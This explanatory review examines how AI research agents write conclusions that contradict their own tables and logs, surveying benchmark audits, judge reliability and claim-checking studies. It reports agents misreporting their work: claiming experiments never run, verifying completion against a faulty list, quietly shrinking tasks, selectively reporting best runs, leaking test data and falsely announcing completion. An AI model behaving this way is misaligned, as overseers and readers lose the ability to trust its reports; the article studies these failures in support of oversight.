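# Catching conclusions that contradict their own tables in AI-written research analyses

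## What it means for a conclusion to contradict its own table

A research agent is a language model that runs code and reads files to carry out an analysis, then writes the report. Some now write whole papers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its university partners that picks a question, runs the experiments and drafts the manuscript. One of its papers scored above the average acceptance threshold at a machine-learning workshop.

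An AI agent's report contains numbers and sentences that interpret them, and sometimes a sentence contradicts the report's own numbers. Finding such an error takes little knowledge of the field, because the correct figures are in a nearby table or in the files that the agent's code wrote while it ran. But Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues observe in *Beyond fabrication* (2026) that readers often never see those files. Catching these errors is therefore a small, concrete case of scalable oversight, the search for ways to let people supervise AI work that is too large or too difficult for them to check unaided.

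### How the text comes apart from the results

The agent first writes and runs code, which produces tables, logs and data files. Some of those results go into the report's tables, usually as averages, and the agent writes the prose last. In The AI Scientist, the agent also takes notes after each experiment in the style of a laboratory journal. The version of the system that starts from human-written code drafts the Results section from those notes. Several rounds of automated editing follow, so the final text about a score is several steps removed from the score itself.

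A conclusion most plainly comes to contradict its table when the agent fixes a bug, reruns the code and updates the table but not the sentence describing it. Editing can also introduce a contradiction without a rerun. *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) gives a schematic example in which a third round of revision turns an accuracy of 81.8% in the data into 84.8% in a rewritten paragraph, while the table two pages later still has the correct value. The paper also reports errors found in real agents' drafts, including a value that the agent had copied from an out-of-date note and that contradicted the data.

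Stale text can also come from the original plan. An agent begins with a hypothesis and may still have its wording in front of it when writing up the results. The writing prompt in *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026) therefore warns that the idea text is preliminary and may not match the experiments the agent eventually ran. The method can also change during the run. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined three runs of the version of The AI Scientist that writes its own code from scratch. They found that the agent had proposed a plug-in for an existing model but built a replacement for the model instead. A score from such a run doesn't measure how well the proposed method works.

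An agent sometimes claims more than its results support even when nothing is out of date. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) reports this failure in *Jr. AI Scientist*, a system that extends an existing paper. The writing agent exaggerated a method's effectiveness beyond what the figures showed and gave plausible but groundless explanations for good results in tables. These errors don't require an intent to deceive. Shen, Wu and colleagues argue in *Beyond the Text* (2026) that agents often revise documents, code and experiments independently of one another, so the three can diverge.

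### What a table can settle

Checking a sentence against a table requires restating it as a claim with four parts: a quantity (mean test accuracy), a condition (this dataset, this model, these runs), a relation (equals, exceeds, falls by) and a value, which can be a number or another entry in the table. Both "The method reaches 73.1%" and "A outperforms B" fit this form. The table supports the claim if the relation holds between the entries that match the quantity and the condition. It contradicts the claim if those entries are present and the relation fails. If an entry is missing, the table leaves the claim undecided. *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* (Saha, Lakshmanan and Ng, 2026) calls these three verdicts "support", "refute" and "not enough info".

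To allow for rounding, Nguyen and Bagci accept a printed number if it differs from the recomputed value by no more than half a unit in its last decimal place. A value of 15.04 may therefore appear as 15.0, but the 15.1 that one agent printed is an error.

Much of the difficulty lies in matching the claim's condition to the right rows of the table. Saha and colleagues use a table from a mining company's sustainability report to check the claim that recycled water made up 55.82% of all operational water use across all years. Over seven years, the rows for all operations add up to 1,099,107 megalitres of recycled water out of 1,968,929 used, which is 55.82%, so the table supports the claim. The same table has a second block for mining operations alone, with identical recycled-water figures but smaller totals. Recycled water's share in that block is 74.8%, so a checker that uses it will wrongly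 reject the claim.

Vague wording is the other obstacle. *Table-Text Alignment* (2025), a study of claims about tables in scientific papers, lists the kinds of claim that gave its annotators trouble, including those with adjectives such as "substantial", those with unclear references such as "this model", and those that depend on a statistical test the table does not contain. Saha and colleagues' system has to turn words like "significant" or "large margin" into a numerical threshold before it computes anything. Two sensible people will pick different thresholds, so part of any disagreement about contradictions is about what the words mean. "Outperforms" is easier to interpret because it means at least a better score.

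### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. An agent trains a baseline and a new method five times each. Every run uses a different random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The agent then reports each method's mean accuracy and standard deviation (SD) over the seeds.

| Method | Mean accuracy | SD over five seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.742 | 0.012 |
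| New method | 0.731 | 0.015 |

The table gives an accuracy of 0.731 for the new method and 0.742 for the baseline, but the text below it says, "The new method improves accuracy." The new method's accuracy is 0.011 lower, so the table contradicts the claim.

It would be too quick to swap in "reduces accuracy". Scores vary from seed to seed, and five seeds is not many. The university textbook chapter *Comparing Two Population Means* covers the usual test for two independent samples with unequal variances, which divides the difference by its standard error:

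$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.012^2}{5} + \frac{0.015^2}{5}} \approx 0.0086, \qquad t = \frac{-0.011}{0.0086} \approx -1.3$$

For hand calculation, the chapter recommends a cautious number of degrees of freedom, the smaller sample size minus one, which is 4 here. With 4, t must be above 2.78 or below −2.78 to be significant at the conventional 5% level, and −1.3 is well short of that. The 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from about −0.035 to +0.013, so the table supports neither an improvement nor a clear loss. A fair conclusion would have been "Scored slightly lower, within the variation between seeds."

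The calculation treats the ten runs as independent. If both methods used the same five seeds and their scores rose and fell together, the seed-by-seed differences could vary much less than the scores in either column. In the extreme case, the differences have an SD of only 0.003 and t is about −8, a very clear loss. Readers can't distinguish these situations from the table because it doesn't give a score for each seed. The result files normally do, so readers can sometimes use them to decide a claim that the table leaves undecided.

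Small changes to the prose produce different errors. The fourth row below is for a version of the table that also lists the new method at 0.758 on an easier test set.

| Sentence in the prose | What the results give | Error |
|---|---|---|
| "The new method improves accuracy." | 0.731 is below 0.742 | Reversed direction |
| "The new method is significantly worse (p < 0.05)." | t ≈ −1.3, p ≈ 0.27 | Misstated significance |
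| "Accuracy falls by 1.1%." | A fall of 1.1 percentage points, or 1.5% of the baseline | Wrong size |
| "On the main test set the new method reaches 0.758." | 0.758 is the score on the easier set | Wrong row |
| "The new method is unsuitable for image recognition." | One dataset, five seeds, an interval that includes zero | Overclaiming |

Confusing percent with percentage points matters more when the base is small than it does at these values. A rise from 2% to 3%, for example, is one percentage point but a 50 percent increase. Nguyen and Bagci found a more obvious error of this kind in a real draft, where an agent reported a change of 48 episodes out of 200 as 48 percentage points instead of 24.

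Unlike in the other cases, no single cell refutes a conclusion that overclaims. The conclusion is broader or more certain than its results support, and someone has to judge how broad a claim five seeds on one dataset can support. A claim of no difference can also go too far. "The two methods perform equally well" would overclaim here because the interval includes a loss of three and a half points.

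### Misattributed, fabricated and unverifiable results

The wrong-row error is a case of misattribution, in which a number exists in the result files but belongs to another experiment, metric, model or run. Alfaqeeh and colleagues give real examples. In one, an agent reported 0.045 as the error of its proposed method, but in the files 0.0453 is a standard deviation from a different run. In another, a paper reported an overhead multiplier of 1.57, but that value appeared in a timing line as a number of seconds. In the invented table, the misattributed 0.758 is also a contradiction, because the table contains the correct value, 0.731. If the agent had never recorded the correct value, 0.758 would still be misattributed, but nothing would show what the number should have been.

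Fabrication means that no computation produced the result. Files alone rarely prove this, because an agent may compute a value without saving it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore label numbers missing from the files "not found" rather than fabricated. In their sample, misattributed values far outnumbered missing ones.

A claim is unverifiable when the available records neither support nor refute it. Shen and colleagues audited a repository whose report gave an image-quality score of 32.24, but their auditing system got 30.66. The system could run only the last stage of the pipeline because the repository's model file was a web page saved under the wrong name. They therefore recorded the case as "Blocked" rather than "Mismatched", which they kept for real conflicts.

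Wang and colleagues make the same distinction, and add that a design change is not a mismatch if the agent documents it and updates its conclusions. Their main rate, however, counts both confirmed mismatches and unverifiable claims. For one system it reached 100% on a set of 16 claims, even though none was a confirmed mismatch. A published rate of "unsupported" claims therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it counts confirmed mismatches, unverifiable claims, or both.

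### Judges, checkers and rates

Much of the evidence on these errors comes from LLM judges, language models that grade another model's work against written criteria. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a typical example, a benchmark in which agents write follow-up papers to existing scientific work. The judge receives each agent's paper, code and logs, along with a list of narrow questions, such as whether the reported numbers can be traced to the logs. It grades every submission four times. An answer needs three of the four votes, and a tie counts as a failure. Repeated grading reduces random variation in the results but doesn't correct an error that the judge makes every time, so judges also need to be tested against people.

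Precision and recall are the usual measures for such a test. Precision is the share of a checker's positive verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds. If a checker reads 200 claims, 10 of them false, and flags 12, of which 9 are false, its precision at detecting errors is 75% and its recall is 90%. If "positive" instead means a claim that the checker passes, the same results give a precision of 99.5% and a recall of 98%, because it passes 188 claims and 187 of them are true. Alfaqeeh and colleagues use the second convention, with traceable claims as the positive class, so their precision figures can't be compared directly with those of a study that counts errors caught.

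Human labels are imperfect too, and researchers usually report how well two people agree. Raw agreement flatters them, because two people who label at random will sometimes coincide. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, take two obstetricians who classify 20 fetal heart traces and agree on 17, or 85%. One calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%, so chance alone would give 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52, and kappa is 0.69. The correction bites hardest when one label is rare, as errors in reports tend to be. If two annotators each call 5% of claims wrong, chance agreement is already 90.5%, and an impressive-looking 93% raw agreement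 yields a kappa of only 0.26.

A claim-level error rate is the share of claims that are wrong, and a report-level rate is the share of reports with at least one wrong claim. The two can differ widely. In one sample, Nguyen and Bagci found that about 4% of the numbers agents added were wrong, and in another experiment, agents working without a check added about 31 numbers per paper. At those rates, about 72% of papers would contain at least one wrong number if errors were independent, and fewer would if errors clustered in a few papers. The grading in *Into the Unknown* shows a similar gap. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 90% of the integrity questions, but only 4 of its 15 papers passed all of them.

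### Reports that agree with their tables and are still wrong

A contradiction is a mismatch between a report and its results, so a report without one may still have results of little value. *ScientistCrew* (2026), a group of agents that writes and checks papers, produced a demonstration paper in which all 107 tagged numbers could be recomputed from the results file. LLM reviewers still gave the paper 4.5 out of 10, mostly because it used two small datasets and lacked obvious controls.

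An interpretation can be wrong even when every reported number is correct. In the experiments behind *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a reviewer re-ran each agent's first draft and reproduced the reported numbers every time. But one draft presented a gain from a set of embeddings (numerical representations of data) as a finding, even though control runs with shuffled embeddings gave changes just as large. The agent had written a rule for qualifying such a finding before it saw the results, but didn't apply the rule in the draft's abstract.

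Shen and colleagues found problems in the code behind the tables. They audited 96 repositories from an automated research system, and 33 reproduced their reported scores. Eight of those 33 still described work that the code did not do. In seven of the 96, test data or labels had leaked into training or tuning. Such leakage inflates the score that the code records, so the sentence in the report matches the table even though the score is misleading.

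## Audits of whole papers written by AI agents

The earliest audits were small. Beel, Kan and Baumgart evaluated The AI Scientist in 2025 and found wrong or invented numbers in four of its seven manuscripts. In the same year, Chen, Xiong and colleagues published MLR-Bench, in which agents choose their own approach to an open-ended machine-learning problem and write a full paper about it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite its finding that coding agents produced fabricated or invalidated results in about 80% of the cases inspected. That figure includes results that were invalid for reasons other than fabrication, so it is not a rate of invented numbers. The 2025 risk report on Jr. AI Scientist gave a developer's account of the exaggerated claims described earlier.

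A much larger audit followed in October 2026. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee and colleagues had nine agents write 135 papers and released the agents' working files along with the judge's verdicts. This allowed Alfaqeeh and colleagues to re-examine the verdicts soon afterwards.

### How the benchmark works

Ten scientists, nearly all of them current or former staff of US Department of Energy laboratories, supplied 15 research problems. Each problem is a follow-up to one of the scientist's own papers, and as far as the scientist knew, nobody had published that follow-up. The fields include quantum computing, plasma physics, computational chemistry and materials science. Some problems have a set target, such as reconstructing a function from fewer measurements than existing methods need. About half are exploratory. In one of these, the agent has to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm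 can tolerate before its output fails, and has to work out which experiment would show this.

Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a specification of the task. The specification listed what had to stay fixed, what the scientist would count as success, which files to deliver and how the agent had to conduct itself. One rule of conduct was that every number in the agent's paper must trace to a log entry. The agents therefore knew in advance what the judge would look for. They also had internet access, no time limit and, for six of the problems, a server with eight high-end graphics processors. Whenever an agent stopped, the researchers relaunched it to review and improve its work, for up to five rounds.

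Claude Opus 5 drafted the grading questions, and the scientists then made 112 edits to the questions and task specifications. One set of questions, the integrity rubric, covers faults that would make a paper untrustworthy whatever it reports, and the other covers the required files and the scientist's conditions for success. To pass a check, a paper has to pass every question in it. GPT-6 Astra graded every paper four times under the voting rule described earlier. The agents spent about 14 hours on each paper on average, and grading took about 28 minutes.

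### What the judge found

None of the 135 papers passed all the checks. Only one was complete, none met every condition the scientist had set, and 114 failed the integrity check.

Lee and colleagues sorted the integrity violations into seven overlapping categories. In 90 papers the text did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have done work it had not done. Agents also used held-out test data during development in 23 papers, drew misleading comparisons or conclusions in 21, misreported baseline results in 15, and presented hard-coded results as computed ones in 2.

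The count of 85 out of 135 (63%) is a better starting point than the headline 114 for estimating how often a paper contradicts its own results. The 21 papers with misleading comparisons or conclusions come closest to a false "A outperforms B". Far more papers have wrong figures, although the counts also depend on how many rubric questions cover each kind of error.

The average conceals a very wide spread between agents.

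| Agent | Papers passing the integrity check (of 15) | Integrity questions passed | Papers whose numbers contradict the evidence (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 64.6% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 14 |
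| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% | 14 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% | 11 |

The judge found contradictory numbers in 77 of the 90 papers by the six agents at the bottom of the table, but in only 8 of the 45 by the three at the top. It found none in GPT-6 Astra's papers. A single rate for "AI-written papers" is therefore nearly meaningless without the name of the agent. Fifteen papers per agent is a small sample, so neighbouring agents in the table could easily swap places on different problems.

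### Which questions the papers failed

A reader can't tell from a failed integrity check whether the agent cheated, was careless or described a method slightly different from the one it ran. Alfaqeeh and colleagues went back to the 2,376 individual integrity questions the judge had answered across all 135 papers. The papers failed 469 of them, about one in five, and the failures cluster in questions that compare the paper with the work behind it.

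| What the question checks | Share failed |
|---|---|
| The paper's description matches the code | 52% |
| Reported numbers trace to recorded outputs | 38% |
| The paper discloses what the agent held fixed | 32% |
| The agent followed the method it had stated in advance | 27% |
| Claims about what the agent ran are true | 26% |
| Baselines are reported honestly | 8% |
| The agent did not report results selectively | 5% |
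| Results are not hard-coded | 1% |
| The agent did not use external code | 1% |

The judge's written justifications illustrate the typical case. One paper claimed 400 training epochs (passes through the training data), but the logs recorded 320. Another claimed ten seeds when the agent had run nine. A third described an "identical schedule" across conditions whose schedules differed, and a fourth described a model term that the final simulation never applied. All of these claims contradict the code or logs, though none is a wrong score in a results table. They resemble a methods section that the agent wrote from its plan and never corrected.

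The near-absence of hard-coded values matters because commentary on such benchmarks tends to call the failures fabrication. Alfaqeeh and colleagues argue that the word suggests the wrong remedy. Most of the numbers they traced by hand existed somewhere in the agent's files, which supports their argument. Searching for invented numbers makes sense when an agent invents results, but an agent that did the work and then described it wrongly needs better record-keeping, such as text that takes its values directly from the result files.

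The 5% for selective reporting deserves less confidence. If an agent runs 40 variants and reports only the best, the reported number still matches a log, so a judge has to notice the other 39 runs to catch the problem. Alfaqeeh and colleagues point to a similar case in InnovationEval, a 2026 study by Owen at the research group Epoch AI. Agents made many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained once Owen removed the selection that went beyond the task's rules.

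Failure rates on individual questions vary as much between agents as the overall results do. On whether the paper matches the code, the failure rate was 0% for GPT-6 Astra, 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 28% for Claude Opus 5.5. The other six agents had rates between 56% and 84%.

### How an all-or-nothing rule raises the count

With 2,376 integrity questions for 135 papers, each paper faces about 18. If an agent passes each question with probability $p$, and its failures are independent of one another, its chance of passing all 18 is

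$$P(\text{paper passes}) = p^{18}$$

An agent that gets 95% of the questions right would pass the check only 40% of the time. To pass 90% of the time, it would need to get 99.4% of them right.

The formula predicts a 67% pass rate for GPT-6 Astra, close to the actual rate of 73%. It predicts 16% for Claude Opus 5.5, whose actual rate was 27%, and 12% for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose actual rate was 40%. Both did better than predicted because their failures are concentrated in a few papers. This also explains why GPT-5.6 Sol passed more papers than Claude Opus 5.5 despite scoring slightly lower on single questions. For the other six agents, the formula predicts a pass rate below 0.1%.

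Lee and colleagues also report results under a softer rule, which requires a paper to pass 90% of the 18 questions and so allows one failure. Under this rule, 13 of GPT-6 Astra's papers pass, as do nine each from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. These are the three best agents, and 10 of their 24 papers that failed under the strict rule now pass. The other six agents still pass with none of their 90 papers, so the total number of failing papers drops only from 114 to 104.

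The same arithmetic roughly reconciles the 38% failure rate on questions about tracing numbers with the 63% of papers whose numbers contradict the evidence. There were about 2.4 such questions per paper, so if failures were independent, about 68% of papers would have at least one. The two figures need not match exactly because the category and the group of questions are not identical.

A strict rule is reasonable for a paper that someone intends to rely on, because one false claim about what an agent ran can invalidate the conclusion. It is less suitable for comparing agents, and it magnifies the effect of the grader's mistakes. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) measures that effect. Its benchmark has 56 tasks that 42 physicists built from their own research, and an agent passes only if its numerical outputs are correct and its work meets every essential criterion. The physicists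 reviewed all 168 runs by GPT-6 Astra at one setting and concluded that nine had been wrongly failed. Those nine were only 6% of the 143 failures, but correcting them raised the pass rate from 14.9% to 20.2%. If the same share of the 114 integrity failures in *Into the Unknown* were mistaken, about seven more papers would pass, in addition to the current 21.

You et al. also tested whether their criteria were too harsh. For 33 tasks, they had the grader mark the task author's own paper or manuscript, and these scored 96.2% on average. *Into the Unknown* has no equivalent check because nobody had yet pursued its follow-up problems, so we don't know how often a careful human team would pass its integrity rubric.

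### Changing the judge

GPT-6 Astra is both the judge and the best-scoring agent in *Into the Unknown*, so it may favour its own work. Another concern is that all 114 failures depend on this one model's verdicts.

Lee and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with criticisms from human scientists. They gave each original paper's author three AI-written follow-ups without saying which agent had written them. The judge's verdicts matched all 41 of the scientists' criticisms about whether a paper had achieved the goal of its follow-up direction. Among criticisms the rubric covered, the verdicts matched about 80% of those about major weaknesses and 69% of those about scientific quality. But the researchers did not ask the scientists to trace a paper's numbers to its logs, so the study does not directly test the integrity verdicts.

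Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the papers with a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, using the same instructions, questions and scoring code. The second judge passed 12 on integrity, while the official judge had passed 6. They agreed on 22 papers, and in seven of the eight disagreements the second judge passed a paper that the official judge had failed. On single integrity questions they agreed 81% of the time, but most answers are passes, so chance agreement is high, and Cohen's kappa was only 0.38.

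Random variation explains little of the disagreement between the two judges, because each is mostly consistent with itself. The official judge's integrity verdict differed between its four readings for only 11 of the 135 papers. Nobody settled the disagreements by hand, so the second judge could be too lenient or the official one too strict. The doubling also can't be extrapolated to the whole benchmark, because the researchers chose the sample to include papers that had passed.

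The official judge and Claude Opus 5.5 ranked the companies in the same order, although their pass rates differed. The official judge failed OpenAI's papers on 3.5% of the integrity questions, Anthropic's on 16.7% and those of the open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) on 27.6%. Claude Opus 5.5 failed them on 1.3%, 8.1% and 23.9%, respectively. Anthropic's model also failed OpenAI's papers least often, which counts against the idea that GPT-6 Astra's lead comes from grading itself.

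Claude Opus 5.5 graded Anthropic's agents most leniently, though with 30 papers the difference between companies was not statistically significant. You et al. saw a similar pattern in physics, where the official grader was GPT-5.6 Sol. Regrading with Claude Opus 5.5 left nearly all the verdicts on GPT-6 Astra unchanged but produced more favourable verdicts for Claude models. Two weak results in the same direction make some favouritism plausible. Such favouritism would affect the gaps between agents more than their order here.

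When several judges check the same papers, the measured fault rate depends on how many of them must agree. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on real requests from scientists, had three LLM judges read each of 1,602 runs and tag its faults. Overclaiming was the most frequent tag. At least one judge applied it to 54.4% of runs, at least two to 26.9% and all three to 12.9%. Judges probably disagree more about overclaiming than about outright contradictions, because identifying it takes more judgement than checking a number against a log.

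### Claims of work that never happened

In half of the papers in *Into the Unknown*, the judge found a claim of completed work that the files did not support. To see how this happens, Lee and colleagues read the full records of 64 runs. In 58, they found what they call lenient self-verification, meaning that the agent treated a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. In 34 runs, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and continued without fixing it. In 21, it reduced the task without permission, for example by running fewer experiments.

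In one run, for example, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of kernels (functions at the core of the quantum algorithm it was studying) at two settings, but the script that launched the experiments included them at only one. The agent then wrote a program to check whether all the runs had finished, using the list of runs in the launch script instead of the original plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never started. Every later review relied on the same faulty list.

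In a second example, GPT-5.6 Sol found that its method beat the baseline on one split of the data but lost when fitted to the full dataset. The method also missed its efficiency target and did worse on all three additional materials. After many attempts to improve it, the agent based the paper on these results and acknowledged the shortfalls. Lee and colleagues count this as a failure to backtrack, which is fair for a benchmark of scientific achievement, but acknowledging the shortfalls is what one would want from an agent whose method had not worked.

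You et al. describe the same weakness in physics and call it circular self-verification, in which the agent's test of its result depends on the assumption that made the result wrong. They list it as a typical example of insufficiently rigorous reasoning, the most common problem among GPT-6 Astra's failed runs, at 48%.

Agents also misreport their progress on simpler tasks than writing a paper. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents had to review a set of files, and in 67.9% of runs they left at least one required file entirely unread. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, in which the agent either claimed a complete review, contradicting its own record, or did not mention the gap. The incomplete runs were also more likely to miss defects that the researchers had planted.

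*FrontierChallenge* (Apodex Team, 2026) tested twelve models, including the team's own, on 97 tasks in scientific fields such as quantum chemistry, molecular dynamics and life science. Each task specifies the question, the data and the files the agent must deliver. The best configurations fully completed 20 tasks. The team then examined the final messages from 970 runs of ten models in the same agent software. Of these runs, 849 fell short, and in 641 of those (75.5%) the final message contained words that claimed completion.

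Statements that the work was complete also appeared in 90.1% of the messages from successful runs, so they are very weak evidence of success. Of all 970 runs, 121 (12.5%) succeeded. Among the runs whose messages included such a statement, about 14.5% did.

The team searched for wording, not for false statements, and a run could fall short because of one defective item in an otherwise good set of files. The result therefore does not measure how often text contradicts results. A separate part of *FrontierChallenge* comes closer to measuring that. LLM judges scored the record of each run on six qualities, including fidelity to what the agent had observed when it ran its code. Fidelity was the highest or nearly the highest of the six scores for every model. The tasks in *Into the Unknown* are far more open, and an agent that chooses its own experiments has more to describe and more chances to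 describe it wrongly. This may explain the difference in results, but the two benchmarks differ in too many other ways, including their judges, to test that.

### Running time, and a paragraph left behind

Longer runs leave more files and more superseded drafts, so one might expect them to produce more errors. At first sight they do. The median run took 2.3 hours for papers that passed the integrity check and 9.2 hours for papers that failed. To separate the effect of time from the effect of the agent, Alfaqeeh and colleagues fitted the regression

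$$R_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log h_i + \alpha_{\text{agent}} + \gamma_{\text{problem}} + \varepsilon_i$$

where $R_i$ is the percentage of integrity questions that paper $i$ passed and $h_i$ is the running time in hours. The terms $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ absorb how good each agent is and how hard each problem is. Without them, $\beta_1$ is −5.2, so a doubling of the running time goes with a score about 3.6 points lower. With them it shrinks to −0.6 and is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The slow agents happen to be the weak ones, and a given agent does no worse on the problems that take it longer. Lee and colleagues reach the same conclusion by comparing rankings.

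Alfaqeeh and colleagues' discussion of running time also contains a real example of text that no longer matches its table. In the first version of the paper, from October 2026, they write that GPT-5.6 Sol has the shortest median running time, the highest scores on both rubrics, and the only papers that pass the integrity check. In the main table, GPT-6 Astra leads on both rubrics and three agents have passing papers. They list GPT-6 Astra's median running time as 1.3 hours, less than half of GPT-5.6 Sol's 2.9. Smaller mismatches include a rank correlation given as −0.302 in the text and −0.324 in the table beside it.

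The contradiction probably arose because the researchers added two agents and updated the tables but did not rewrite the passage. A figure caption in the same passage refers to 105 papers, the number seven agents would produce on 15 problems. The experiment's description gives the number of agents as nine but names only seven, leaving out GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. If those two rows are removed from the main table, everything the passage states about GPT-5.6 Sol is true.

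None of this changes the count of 114 failures, which agrees with the main table and with the verdicts that Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-analysed. It does make it unclear which agents the review of 64 runs covered. Lee and colleagues write that they drew the sample from "the 105 submissions" and that it covers all nine agents, but the nine agents wrote 135 papers. If the sample came from only the original seven agents, the finding of lenient self-verification in 58 of 64 runs does not cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, two of the only three agents that ever passed the integrity check.

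## Claim-by-claim checks of AI analyses in medicine, finance and literature research

Three other studies from 2026 check AI-written reports claim by claim, each against a different source. The medical study compares an agent's summary of its results with the agent's own logs. The other two use outside sources, which are company filings in the finance study and the documents a report cites in the literature study. The error rates from the three studies therefore aren't directly comparable.

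### Accurate text about faulty results

In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the public dataset from an earlier study of neovascular age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. The dataset covers 7,802 eyes treated at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The earlier study's code was also public, so the researchers knew what a correct analysis should produce.

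The agent worked in three modes. Chat can't run scripts on its own, Code runs them on the user's computer, and Cowork has the most freedom and can choose its own programming language. The agent did three tasks three times in each mode, for a total of 27 runs. One task was only to propose research questions. In the other two, the agent analysed how long eyes took to reach good vision, how long they kept it and how long they took to decline to poor vision. It followed its own plan in one and the researchers' plan in the other. One of the 18 analysis runs failed completely, leaving 17.

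Each of the 17 runs produced a summary of the numerical results and a manuscript-style narrative. The researchers compared the summaries with the logs line by line, and the numbers matched in nearly all runs. A clinician then graded the narratives on interpretation, clinical implications and agreement with the earlier study's paper. Only 8 of the 17 were satisfactory on all three, and 2 contained clinically meaningful errors. According to the study's text, the other 7 had minor issues "in one dimension", but in its table of grades, 3 of them have issues in two.

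Both results can be true because the two checks used different standards. The abstract describes the narratives as checked against the logs, but according to the methods section the clinician compared them with the earlier paper, which the agent never received. The grading notes for seven of the nine imperfect narratives list a difference from that paper, such as an effect of ethnicity that the paper didn't report. Some of those narratives may describe the agent's own output correctly.

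Many errors also entered through the code, before the agent wrote any text. In seven of the nine runs that followed the agent's own plan, it dropped 184 of the 5,978 eyes that belonged in the first analysis. Wu and colleagues traced six of these cases to a strict inequality that wrongly excluded the boundary value. All six runs in the Chat and Code modes made this mistake, so repeating the analysis in those modes would not have exposed it. In other runs, the agent included the number of injections in its statistical model although the plan excluded it. Checking a summary against its log would not catch these errors if the summary accurately reported the resulting figures.

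In one of the two serious errors, a Cowork run split the patients' records into too many time intervals, giving 83,088 rows instead of 35,949, and its output reversed the relationship between starting vision and how long good vision lasted. The agent wrote that better starting vision was "paradoxically associated with shorter duration" of good vision, but it didn't go back to the code. Although the statement is medically wrong, it agrees with the agent's results.

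In the other serious case, the agent reported that the choice of drug significantly affected the time to good vision and concluded that aflibercept was superior. The earlier paper had found no such effect. This could be a contradiction in the sense used here, but Wu and colleagues leave open whether the agent invented the significance or overinterpreted a real result.

The unit problem was subtler. The analysis estimates a hazard ratio, the factor by which the rate of reaching an outcome changes when a patient characteristic changes. In five runs, the agent reported a hazard ratio of 1.075 for each additional letter that a patient could read on an eye chart at the start. Clinicians usually give this figure per five letters, and

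$$1.075^5 \approx 1.44$$

which is almost exactly the reference value of 1.434. The agent's number was therefore correct and matched its log. But a reader who assumed the usual unit would think that five letters raised the rate by 7.5% instead of 44%.

The undisclosed rerun happened in a Chat run. The agent planned to treat vision as a continuous measure in steps of five letters, but its script entered vision as categories and crashed. The summary gave results from a corrected rerun without mentioning the crash or the change. Those numbers came from a real computation, but anyone who ran the original script would get an error. Wu and colleagues recommend checking that the summary and the script belong to the same log.

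A test of the model's memory provides further evidence that the agent copied numbers faithfully from its logs. Without any files, Claude recalled the published cohort of 5,978 eyes and the hazard ratio of 1.43. In its analyses, it still reported the figures its code had produced, including 5,794 eyes and a ratio of 1.329.

The study covers one model and one cleaned dataset. Even a perfect record over 17 summaries would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 16%. *Faithful by Design* (2026) found a partly similar pattern in summaries of clinical trials. One annotator compared the summaries with the trial records. On a scale from 1 to 3 (best), the summaries averaged 2.73 for conveying statistical claims correctly but only 1.55 for avoiding unsupported claims. Numbers were less reliable than in the eye study. The summaries scored 2.29 for factual accuracy, and their numerical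 results were often imprecise or wrong.

### Few wrong claims, many affected memos

Investment memos are useful for studying how small errors add up because each contains dozens of checkable claims. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,440 memos, written by four agents covering 30 large companies in each of 12 quarters. The agents were Codex with GPT-5.5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8-flash. For each memo, the agent received the company's official documents for that quarter, such as its regulatory filing and earnings release, and had to use only those.

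A program split the memos into 77,272 claims. A second program checked that the company, period, unit and accounting definition agreed, then looked for matching evidence in the same documents. It labelled a claim "refuted" only if matching evidence directly contradicted it. If a figure was missing, it labelled the claim "unverified". Between 5% and 11% of claims received that label, depending on the agent.

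The program refuted 1.17% to 1.77% of each agent's claims, but 36.9% to 41.1% of each agent's memos contained at least one refuted claim. Most of the refuted claims gave a wrong value, and others gave a wrong growth rate. Codex also wrote 132 times that a company had not disclosed a figure that was in the documents.

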